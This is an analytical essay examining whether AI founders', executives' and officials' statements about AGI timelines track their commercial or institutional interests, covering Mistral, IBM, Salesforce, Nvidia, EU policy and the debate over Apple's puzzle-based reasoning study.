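François Chollet is the clearest example of a founder who praised the competition. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a system can learn a new task from a few examples. LLMs did badly on it for years, and in June 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years by drawing attention and money to LLMs. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent on ARC. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump in ability and told people to revise their intuitions about AI. A few weeks later he and Mike Knoop launched Ndea, which combines deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic search for a short program that solves a problem.

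Chollet praised o3's result even though he was about to pitch an alternative to the big laboratories' methods and so had reason to belittle it. His praise is evidence of his honesty, since it made Ndea's approach look less necessary. In 2025 he also said that his estimate for AGI had shortened from about ten years to about five. That is weaker evidence, because a five-year wait suits investors better than a ten-year one.

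Fei-Fei Li has less need to argue that LLMs will fail. Her company, World Labs, makes models that generate three-dimensional scenes, which people can use in design, games and robotics whatever happens to chatbots. It raised about $1 billion in February 2026, and in November DeepLearning.AI's *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO* (2026) reported that the company had released a system called Atlas to developers. Li has described LLMs as eloquent but lacking experience of the world, and calls spatial intelligence the next frontier. This is milder than LeCun's "dead end", as one would expect from someone who sells a complement to LLMs. In 2024 she said she did not know what AGI meant. That may simply have been true, since she had spent most of her career in universities, where few people used the term.

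Like LeCun, David Silver held his view of how to build AI long before he could raise money for it. He led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and later worked on AlphaZero, which learned the game without human examples. In 2021 he and three colleagues argued in *Reward Is Enough* that a system could develop general intelligence by learning to maximize a reward. In 2025 he and Richard Sutton wrote that AI trained on human data was approaching its limits and should learn mainly from its own experience. Within a year he founded Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5.1 billion in April 2026.

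Silver and LeCun hold incompatible views about what comes next. LeCun's 2022 paper includes a section titled "Reward is not enough", a direct response to Silver's paper "Reward is enough", and he has long considered trial and error too slow a way to learn about the world. World Labs generates scenes in the visual detail that LeCun thinks a world model should ignore. The founders agree mainly that LLMs are insufficient, a claim they all gain from. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they also agreed on an approach that only one of them could sell.

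### Whether founding a company proves belief

The natural defense of these founders is that they acted on their opinions. LeCun gave up a senior position at one of the world's richest companies at 65, Silver left DeepMind, and Sutskever left OpenAI. Committing several years of a career is stronger evidence of belief than a public statement, because a person who secretly thought that LLMs would reach AGI in two years would be foolish to spend those years on something else.

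This defense is partly right. A researcher who has doubted LLMs since 2022 is much more likely to found a company like AMI than one who admires them. In that case the belief led to the financial interest, rather than the other way around, as critics usually allege. The same is true of many people who joined OpenAI or Anthropic because they already expected AGI soon. But investors tend to choose confident founders, so the public hears most from sincere people with unusually strong opinions, and their sincerity is little evidence that they are right.

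Investors' money also reduces what a founder risks. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a company that would be worth $60 billion if it succeeded, and could otherwise earn $100 million over the same period in a senior job. The founder's share would be worth $6 billion, so on money alone, founding the company is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 1.7 percent. A cautious person would want better odds, and later investors would reduce the founder's share. Even so, founding the company shows only that the founder thinks it has some realistic chance, which is a weaker claim than the public one that LLMs are a dead end.

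If AMI fails, its backers could lose $1.03 billion. LeCun would lose time, some reputation and shares that had been valued only in a funding round. The loss of reputation may be the largest of these because he has a Turing Award, but he had already tied his reputation to world models, and staying at Meta would not have protected it if LLMs had reached human level.

LeCun's choice of method is better evidence of his views than his decision to start a company. Famous researchers could also raise money for LLMs in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion that July at a $12 billion valuation, several times AMI's valuation eight months later. LeCun could probably have found investors for a similar company, and it would have been easier to explain to them. His choice of world models is therefore good evidence that he thinks they have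 better prospects than another LLM laboratory would. It is weaker evidence of what he thinks about LLMs in general, because a newcomer might avoid a method that works very well if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already dominate it.

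## European competitive positioning

Mistral entered the LLM business in 2023, when much richer American companies already led it. Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google's DeepMind, founded the company in Paris with two former Meta researchers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Its models compete with American ones on price and quality, but Mistral also sells technological sovereignty, a state's or region's ability to use key technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Its leaders have argued for European sovereignty from early on but have been less consistent about AGI. Mensch said in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI, and Lample said in 2026 that it was probably coming very soon.

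### Why either forecast can help a region that is behind

European AI companies need to give customers a reason to choose a model that is not the best, and a long timeline to AGI provides one. If AGI is far off, a bank that wants software to summarize contracts may prefer a cheap model that its engineers can adapt and run on the bank's own machines. A six-month lag behind the best American model matters little to that bank. Governments can also leave the most expensive research to others and spend their money on helping companies use AI.

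A short timeline supports a different request, for public funding of European data centers and models. If AI will soon do most economically valuable work, a foreign government that can cut off access to it has enormous power over Europe. Much of the funding would probably go to Mistral, the best-known European developer of large models.

Each forecast also carries a risk for Mistral. If ordinary models are good enough, customers don't have to buy European ones. 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026) reports that a Mistral customer halved its costs by switching to Qwen, GLM and Kimi, which are Chinese open-weight models, and running them on servers in Europe. If AGI is two years away, governments may decide that Europe has already lost. A short timeline helps Mistral only when people also believe that it can catch up, and Mensch has been telling them that it can. Constantin reported that in September 2026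 he called the American lead "not extremely large". In October he put Mistral only a few months behind, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

### Mistral's business when its founders spoke

Mensch made his best-known remark on AGI in an April 2024 interview with *The New York Times*: "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" (quoted in Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*). He called the fascination with AGI "very religious" and added that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in it.

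At the time, Mistral had raised a little over $500 million, a small fraction of what Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. It had no data centers of its own. It gave away some models and sold others, including Mistral Large, a closed model released in February along with a Microsoft partnership. A company in that position benefits if customers think the race to AGI is a fantasy, because its rivals' extra billions then look like less of an advantage. Hogg suggested another motive, pointing out that Mensch also wanted light regulation.

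The comparison with religion is a weak argument. It may explain why some people want to believe in AGI, but a machine doesn't have to be godlike to match people at most work. Mensch was also not skeptical of AI in general. In the same interview he said that workers would need to retrain within about two years, which would not help if he was trying to reassure legislators.

Mistral's commercial position improved in 2025 for reasons that had little to do with AGI. Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, reported that Mensch had seen a "tremendous increase" in European business in the two months after Donald Trump returned to office, though Mensch said he did not know whether the two were connected. Mistral's customers included the insurer Axa and the food company Mars. In September, ASML, the Dutch maker of advanced chipmaking machines, invested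 €1.3 billion and became Mistral's largest shareholder.

| Date | Statement about AGI | Mistral's business at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Mensch does not believe in it | Just over $500 million raised, no data centers of its own |
| January 2026 | Mensch calls it "a north star" | ASML is the largest shareholder |
| Late May 2026 | Lample says it is probably coming "very soon" | New data center near Paris, deals with Airbus and BMW |
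| June 2026 | Mensch calls it a "poor point concept" | €4 billion plan for data centers in France and Sweden |

Mensch softened his language in 2026 but did not start predicting AGI. In January he told the *Big Technology* podcast that companies are complex systems and that "you can't solve that with a single abstraction like AGI" (quoted in Global Advisors' *Quote*). He called AGI "a north star", meaning a direction in which to keep improving. That month he also told students that developers did not yet know how to build systems that understand people or the physics of materials, as École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026) reported. In February he said warnings of extreme risk were often "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*.

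Mensch's point about complex systems is also a sales argument. Mistral earns money by adapting models to a customer's data and procedures. If a customer expected to buy an AGI next year that could learn the business by itself, it would have less reason to pay Mistral's engineers to adapt a model now. This gives Mensch a stronger commercial reason to play down AGI than he had when Mistral was mainly releasing models.

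Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, expressed a very different view in the last week of May. Gizmodo's *Mistral CEO Says the Pope’s Comments Are a Big Problem* quotes him telling *The Wall Street Journal* that "we are probably going to see AGI or superintelligence" very soon. He said Europe therefore needed access to such models, which might cure cancer, and that without access "we can only imagine how bad it is going to be". At the time, Mistral was announcing a 10-megawatt data center near Paris and new deals with Airbus and BMW, and it already had an agreement to supply the French armed forces.

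Mensch made his own case for European AI that spring without relying on AGI. On May 12 he told a French parliamentary inquiry that Europe had two years to secure a share of the industry, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. He explained the economics in a CNBC interview published on June 2, which *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026) transcribes. He expects AI to cost companies about a tenth of what they spend on wages. European wages total roughly $9 trillion a year, so a tenth would be $900 billion, which he rounded up to a little over $1 trillion. Europe already pays about $250 billion a year for digital services to American companies, which reinvest much of that money in research at home. If Europe imports its AI too, both the deficit and the technological gap will grow.

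Mensch was vague about whether he meant a trillion a year or a trillion over five years. Either way, he was forecasting a huge industry that would not have to include AGI. According to the summary published with the transcript, he called AGI a "poor point concept", apparently objecting to the idea that it would arrive at a single moment.

### Changed evidence, a changed sales case, or two opinions

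Better evidence could explain Lample's remark, since AI went from chatbots that answered questions in April 2024 to agents that could finish long programming jobs by May 2026. But Mensch had the same evidence, and he did not conclude that AGI was a useful idea, though he did revise his view of what models can do. In October 2026 he told French radio that Mistral's newest model, Large 4, could work on a task for hours.

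Mistral's commercial incentives also changed. It planned to have 200 megawatts of computing capacity by 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030, and its owners could recover that investment only if demand for AI kept growing very fast. Its customers now included armies and aircraft makers, who worried more about losing access to AI than about its price. Lample's forecast suited both the investment and these customers, and he tied it directly to European access.

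Mistral did not need AGI to argue for sovereignty, which weakens this explanation. Mensch told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Europe needed its own champion because it could not trust American competitors to set the rules, and he dismissed AGI in the same interview. In 2026 he was asking lawmakers and investors for far more support. A prediction that AGI was close would have helped him get it, but he cited trade figures instead.

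The dates best fit a disagreement between the founders. Lample's forecast and Mensch's dismissal appeared within about a week of each other, and both men owned shares in the same company and knew how good its models were. Unless Lample shared Mensch's doubts in 2024, the two statements can be explained without anyone at Mistral having changed his mind about AGI. Microsoft's executives differed in the same way when Suleyman predicted a short timeline while Nadella still wanted to see the growth figures.

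Mensch and Lample may differ on AGI partly because of their jobs as Mistral's chief executive and chief scientist. A chief scientist has to recruit researchers, many of whom want to work on AGI, while a chief executive who sells to manufacturers has to convince them that the product is useful this year. They may also partly disagree about words, since Mensch objects to AGI as a concept and Lample used the term interchangeably with superintelligence. Mensch didn't embrace AGI once Mistral had data centers to fill, so it would be misleading to say that the company did.

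### Sovereignty without a forecast

The argument about access became much more persuasive on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic suspended its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days because of the US government's security concerns. 虎嗅网 notes that European banks, hospitals and government departments lost their best tools because of a decision made in another country. A commentary in Fortune (2025) had already asked what would happen if the Pentagon disabled AI agents that Europe's missile defenses relied on. Neither case involves AGI, and losing access to a model is a problem for a hospital that depends on it even if the model is far from human ability.

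Mensch's October essay, "Build or surrender", is about this kind of dependence. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes his argument that the owner of a closed model sets its price, decides what customers may do with it and chooses which versions stay available. The internet was different because it ran on protocols that nobody owned. Mensch also rejected the cheaper option of running other countries' open models, writing, "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence." A company that runs those models has no say over later releases or their licenses.

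Mensch profits if Europe agrees. A month after investors had valued Mistral at €21 billion, the company planned to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year and to raise more money to pay for it. In July he had warned companies that closed providers keep their data and compete with them, and Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, remarked that the pitch "ends at Mistral's door". Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, makes the better objection that, for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is also somebody else's model. Mistral announced Large 4 on October 6 and promised its weights by the end of the month, but by October 26 it had released neither the weights nor a license. Its customers were waiting on a supplier's decision, which is what Mensch had warned them about, although they had the advantage of a supplier under European law.

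Mensch's opponents also have commercial interests. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, thinks a competitive European frontier lab is unrealistic and that Europe should build applications on models it buys. Legora builds such applications, so it gains if public money goes to companies that use AI instead of companies that train it. Jarek Kutylowski of the German translation company DeepL sides with Mensch. He argues that employers are shifting some of their spending from software engineers' salaries to AI models, and that this money goes abroad if Europe has no models of its own.

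Some writers with no model to sell also reject the idea that Europe must race. Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* argues that Europe needs the most useful models rather than the most powerful. It responds to *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published the day before the June suspension, in which Europe becomes irrelevant because it invests too little in AI. The economist Cristina Caffarra wants Europe to depend less on American technology, yet her *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) attacks the claim that Europe is finished within five years without frontier models. She thinks such a short timeline can weaken Europe's sovereignty by making governments so desperate for a deal that they offer American cloud companies permits and tax breaks in exchange for access.

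*Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance* takes the contrary view that specialized models will not hold their market, because no specialized application can compete with one that uses ten or a hundred times more computing power. On this point, the sovereignty argument does depend on a forecast of AI progress. A specialized European model may soon be worse even at its own specialty if general models keep improving quickly, but it may stay competitive for years and cost much less to run if they level off.

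### Mistral and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act began as a proposal to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models, which are large models that other companies adapt for many purposes. Its June 2023 draft required those developers to assess and reduce foreseeable risks and to register their models.

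More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter that month warning that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. One of the organizers was Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, who had become an adviser to Mistral. Goldman describes him as a confidant of President Emmanuel Macron and says he counts as a "cofounder" of Mistral. He owned shares in the company, so he stood to gain if the rules were light. In October he warned that the Act could kill Mistral. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties.

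Mensch explained Mistral's position in a post on X that November. He supported the Act as a law on product safety, but compared foundation models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, and legislators respond by banning the malware. He wanted the Act to regulate applications in the same way, and expected the companies that built them to demand safe models from suppliers such as Mistral.

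Mensch could have made this argument even if he expected AGI soon. But it relies on the assumption that models are passive tools whose behavior gives legislators no reason to treat them differently from other software. Agents have made that assumption much less plausible, because they need monitoring that a programming language does not. Mensch told CNBC in September 2026 that when agents have many tools, "they can go and do things that you do not expect", and that Mistral supplies its customers with systems to monitor them.

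Mistral also argued for light rules on grounds of competitiveness, which was somewhat misleading. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on documentation duties for general-purpose models, with lighter ones for many open models, and on stricter duties for models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. About eleven weeks later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a closed flagship model. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, complained that lawmakers had nearly given up the rules for the sake of European champions and that "European regulators have been played". Microsoft's investment was too small to make Mistral an American company, but it weakened the claim that light rules would keep Europe independent.

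Mensch's comments about God and AGI came in April 2024, a month after the Parliament had approved the final text of the Act, which counts against the idea that he denied AGI in order to defeat the law. His doubts would have been more likely to weaken the Act if he had expressed them six months earlier. Regulators were still a useful audience, however, because the EU had yet to write the code of practice explaining how developers could comply.

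In July 2025 Mistral agreed to sign the finished code, including its chapter on the most serious risks. The same month Mensch joined dozens of other European executives in asking the EU to postpone important parts of the Act for two years. A long AGI timeline would have supported the request, since a two-year delay is easier to justify if AI will change slowly in that time, but the executives argued mainly that the rules were unclear and overlapping.

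### The Commission president's forecast

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the EU's annual budget conference on May 20, 2025, that when officials negotiated the current budget, they had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

Von der Leyen was asking for a more flexible budget. She argued that nobody could predict where innovation would lead by the end of the 2028–2034 budget, so the EU should be able to move money quickly. The Commission proposes and carries out the EU budget, and it gains discretion if member states fix less of the spending in advance. A short AGI timeline can therefore benefit the Commission as an institution, even without shares to hold or a product to sell. Von der Leyen may also simply have believed what she said.

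In November 2025 more than 70 scientists and other experts signed a letter calling on her to retract the statement. Asked for its evidence under the EU's rules on access to documents, the Commission had cited its staff's expertise and a review of the scientific literature, but also public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang. The signatories replied that the executives' statements were marketing claims by people with a financial interest, and that repeating them did nothing to help develop useful AI.

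The signatories were right to criticize the sources. A public body that forecasts human-level reasoning within a year should be able to offer better evidence than the word of three executives who profit from the prediction. Some of the signatories also had interests, though milder ones, because academics compete with AI infrastructure for research money, and those who had built careers on criticizing AI hype had a position to defend. These interests don't affect their complaint about the evidence, which anyone can check.

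Her forecast was nevertheless fairly accurate. She did not define "approach human reasoning", which is a lower bar than AGI, but in the year she named, AI helped to resolve many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. At least in mathematics, AI had approached human reasoning by any ordinary meaning of the phrase. The Commission had relied on forecasters with a stake in the matter, and they were roughly correct on this point.

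In her State of the Union address in September 2026, von der Leyen said that Europe could benefit enormously from AI without developing the frontier technology itself. Jim Hagemann Snabe, an AI adviser to the Commission, argued that month for concentrating on productivity. Only about 20 percent of EU companies used AI in 2025, so there was plenty of room for this approach. Her two speeches do not fit the pattern in which people who expect AGI soon want a European laboratory and people who expect it later are content to buy American models. Cost probably mattered more than timing. Supporters of her approach say that a generation of frontier models costs hundreds of millions of euros and the next will cost billions, and they doubt Europe can find that much money.

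### The November appeal to EU leaders

EU leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on November 13, 2026. According to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton briefed them while the EU's plan for very large data centers, known as gigafactories, was stalling. Mensch asked for speed, money and coordination, and said that decisions in the next two years would shape the industry for a decade. *中美搁那争呢，咱欧洲也得入局* (观察者网, 2026) contrasts his position with that of Altman and Amodei, who had called that year for AI development to slow down. A company that is behind has an obvious reason to dislike a slowdown, unless it applies only to the leading companies.

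According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), von der Leyen told the summit that seven gigafactories would mobilize about €30 billion, and that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty more broadly. She evidently still saw a case for spending on infrastructure, even though she preferred using AI to building it.

Five days later, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists released an open letter to the leaders, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). The group is named for its plan to include one entrepreneur and one scientist from each of the 27 member states. Euronews' *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026) lists the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, Yann LeCun and the heads of ElevenLabs and Lovable among the signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*, adds Octave Klaba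 of the French cloud company OVHcloud and the chief executive of DeepL.

The letter calls for simpler rules, including a single legal form under which a company could operate across the EU. It also calls for pension savings to flow into growing European companies, a dedicated AI allocation in the 2028 to 2034 EU budget, and well-funded research institutions modeled on the ELLIS Institutes. It calls on the EU to direct its current IT spending toward European AI providers until the new budget begins.

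Most of the signatories would gain from at least one of these requests. OVHcloud and DeepL could sell more to public bodies, startups would find it easier to raise money, and the scientists would have better-paid posts and more computing power. LeCun's Paris company, AMI Labs, could also benefit. The letter is openly a request for support by the people who would receive it.

The letter was urgent because budget negotiations were already under way, and it warns that anything left out "will not exist before 2035". LeCun, who thinks LLMs are a dead end, can sign that, and so can someone who expects LLMs to reach AGI in 2028. Several of the requests would also make sense under either forecast. The think tank CFG looked for policies that would work in different AI futures, and the first on its list is a unified European capital market, much as the letter proposes.

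The request about IT spending is harder to separate from the timeline. If models improve slowly, a ministry that buys a European product gives up little and helps a local supplier grow. If the best American models improve very quickly, the ministry may spend years using much weaker tools than it could have had, though a decision in Washington would not cut off its access to the European product.

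## Vendors, late entrants and universities

A ministry deciding whether to buy a European model now or wait for something better faces the same choice as any company buying AI. Businesses that sell software to these customers need them to buy now.

### Selling software before AGI arrives

A vendor of AI tools wants customers to think AGI is at least a few years away, because they have less reason to buy a tool they expect to replace soon. Suppose a tool costs $1 million to install and saves the buyer $500,000 a year after running costs, so it pays for itself in two years. A buyer who expects a general system to replace it after one year would expect to lose $500,000, while one who expects to use it for ten years would expect to gain $4 million. The vendor also wants customers to be excited about AI, so its best message is that today's AI is valuable and AGI is a distraction.

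In late 2025, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, put the chance that approaches centered on LLMs would ever deliver AGI at zero to one percent, according to eeNews Europe. His stated reason was that LLMs are powerful statistical engines that developers would have to combine with other methods. He also called LLMs "here to stay" and expected them to unlock trillions of dollars in business productivity once costs had fallen by a factor of about 30 over five years.

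In the same interview, Krishna said there was "no way" companies such as Google and Amazon could profit at their current rate of data center spending (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *IBM CEO warns there’s ‘no way’ hyperscalers like Google and Amazon will*). He estimated that filling a one-gigawatt data center costs about $80 billion. Companies pursuing AGI had announced around 100 gigawatts, which would cost $8 trillion, and he thought they would need about $800 billion of profit a year just to pay the interest. This calculation can't support his doubts about AGI because it depends on those doubts being right. A system that could do most economically valuable work might well earn $800 billion a year.

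IBM has a lot to gain if customers agree with Krishna. Caixin's *【商圈】放弃大模型 克里希纳能否带领IBM完成大象转身？* (2026) describes IBM as having given up on large models in favor of specialized ones and software subscriptions, while losing consulting business to AI. Millward's *IBM CEO Krishna* (2026) reports an August 2026 interview in which Krishna asked, "Who can stick with you for the next five to 10 years?" That pitch works only on customers who expect to need a supplier like IBM for that long.

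IBM's experience also shows how a vendor can lose when customers turn their attention to frontier models. In July 2026 Krishna warned investors about a weak quarter, and IBM's shares fell by more than 25 percent. *IBM CEO’s Letter To Investors Spoke To Deeply Held Leadership Principle* (Millward, 2026) reports that he mainly blamed customers who had delayed infrastructure projects to stock up on data center components, but also said that reports about the security abilities of a new Anthropic model had "distracted" them. The distraction came from an existing model, not AGI. It also came seven months after his zero-to-one-percent estimate, so it can't explain the estimate.

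Krishna's later remarks also suit IBM's commercial interests. *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026) reports that in October he told analysts that "deploying more models or building more agents will not be enough" and presented four IBM platforms as the answer. In November he forecast that open-weight models would process 80 percent of all tokens within three to five years, according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens*. IBM releases open-weight models and sells software for running those of other companies.

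The best defense of Krishna is that IBM's customers would buy just as readily if he said AGI was ten years away, so the commercial motive doesn't explain why his estimate is close to zero. The estimate is also hard to test, because developers already connect LLMs to search engines, calculators and programming tools. If such a system reached AGI, Krishna could say that it had combined LLMs with other methods, as he expected.

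Marc Benioff runs Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service. In September 2024 the company launched Agentforce, a set of AI agents for that work. Soon afterward Benioff said that "we all got drunk on the ChatGPT Kool-Aid" and that the future lay in agents, according to Quartz. In 2025 he called the industry's obsession with AGI "hypnosis" and said the job title "AGI head" sounded like an oxymoron (Gizmodo, *Marc Benioff Can’t Get Enough of the AI Hype*). Salesforce was by then selling agents to customers who might otherwise have waited for AGI.

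Benioff's stated reason was that AI made people much more productive but was not dependable enough to automate their jobs fully (Kahn, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment*). Within weeks he also said that agents had let Salesforce cut about 4,000 customer support jobs (Windows Central, *AI agents reduce Salesforce workforce by 4,000*). Agents can replace support workers without being AGI, but the cuts make his reassurance about employment less convincing.

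Salesforce's own researchers produced better evidence for his position than he did. In 2025 they tested LLM agents on typical sales and service tasks, and the agents succeeded only 35 percent of the time when a task took several rounds of conversation. The result is hard to dismiss as marketing because it was awkward for a company that sells such agents. However, the test covered only the models of 2025 and could not show how long the weakness would last. Salesforce also had a stake in Anthropic through its venture fund, so it would profit if the frontier laboratories succeeded.

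### Nvidia's two audiences

Nvidia benefits when its customers expect AGI soon, because they want chips now. But legislators who are frightened of AI may hurt its business by restricting exports or slowing the training of large models. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, therefore has reason to promise progress and play down danger, as he did in 2026.

In March, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had defined AGI as an AI that could build and run a technology company worth a billion dollars. According to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell*, Huang thought an AI would qualify even if its company made one popular app, earned the money and then went out of business. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, pointed to recent research papers that contradicted his claim and proposed new ways to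 measure AGI.

PCWPlus' *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI* reported that by late August Huang considered the debate about AGI pointless and said that useful, profitable work mattered instead. About a week later he declared on X that "AGI has arrived". According to Duprey's *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (2026), Huang was responding to the news that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's chips. Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reported that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 of them and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, fairly describes the post, though GPT-6 Astra was also a very capable model.

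At the All-In Summit later that month he again agreed that AGI had arrived, but he used yet another definition, excellence at one task, which is close to the opposite of general intelligence. 华尔街见闻's *黄仁勋发声* (2026) quotes him as saying that a self-driving car doesn't need to make him an omelette and is already superintelligent within driving.

Huang also attacked Dario Amodei's latest warning about AI, which put a probability on the extinction of civilization. He said the number was made up and publishing it was irresponsible. He listed earlier predictions that he said had failed, including that AI would replace radiologists within five years and write 90 percent of code within a year. He was right about radiologists. The coding forecast was too early, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so it was a poor example of a baseless fear.

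Donald Trump phoned in during the event, called the talk of AI doom a hoax and promised to support data centers. Huang praised him for seeing through it. Trump's administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, so Trump is one of the people best able to reward Huang for playing down the danger. That same month Huang urged technology companies to continue despite the warnings, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*.

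The chip rules changed several times around these statements. In April 2025 the US government required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in China. On November 19, 2026, the government tightened the rules by requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers, including those abroad, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). By early December Congress was considering stricter controls.

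Huang declared AGI in March, after the export rules had loosened, and again in September, about ten weeks before they tightened. The timing of his claims did not track changes in the rules, and the claims worked against him in one respect, because a senator has a better argument for keeping Nvidia's chips out of China if they have produced AGI. Huang avoided most of this problem by describing AGI as something harmless, such as a short-lived app or a good driver.

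Huang's best safety argument is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He said that a company can do this internally but still has to test a product before releasing it, so ordinary engineering controls apply. That is reasonable for products, but it doesn't cover harm from a system a laboratory is already using internally. Huang also had something to lose by attacking Amodei, since Anthropic buys Nvidia's chips and Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. He had played down the danger well before the disputes of 2026, comparing AI to a microwave in 2023, but Nvidia already faced export controls that year.

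### Apple's puzzle experiments

A company that trails in AI gains if the leading approach turns out to be a dead end. Investors may forgive it for spending less, and customers have less reason to switch to a rival. Apple was in this position in June 2025, when critics considered its AI much weaker than OpenAI's and it had delayed an improved version of Siri. That month its researchers published a paper that many readers took as proof that LLMs could not reason.

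In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out a long series of steps before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

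Ordinary LLMs matched reasoning models on the easy puzzles and sometimes beat them. Reasoning models did better on the medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on the hard ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the correct algorithm barely helped. The paper suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The psychologist Gary Marcus called it a knockout blow for LLMs in an essay that the computer science magazine Communications of the ACM republished.

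The most damaging rebuttal concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The researchers had included these unsolvable puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. When he asked for a program that would solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, the models did very well in a few trials.

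The Decoder reported that Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke and that it contained errors. His own figures weaken his argument about length, because the output limit should have mattered only at about 13 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and most models failed before nine. But he was right that some of the river-crossing puzzles could not be solved with the boat size given.

Lawrence Chan's *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025) is a more careful rebuttal. Chan, who works at the evaluation group METR, repeated part of the experiment. At nine disks or more, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the answer would be too long, gave the correct algorithm and then listed incorrect moves without working them out, which explains why its reasoning got shorter. Chan added that he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either and would write a program instead. *A Comment On "The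 Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) also attributed the collapse partly to the test, and called it an "agentic gap".

Apple's researchers revised the paper that November. They removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and replied that the main result still held. With eight disks, the first mistake usually came around the 40th move, far too early to be caused by a shortage of space. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

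Independent tests supported each side on different points. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four but had the most trouble with five pairs in a boat for three, so longer puzzles were not necessarily harder. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that models never ran out of room on puzzles of up to eight disks, which also counts against Lawsen's explanation.

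Later work offered a less dramatic explanation for the collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a version of the Tower of Hanoi with randomly labeled disks, so that models could not rely on a memorized solution. Accuracy still collapsed, but it matched the pattern expected from small random errors building up over a long task. This explanation resembles LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, except that developers can address these errors.

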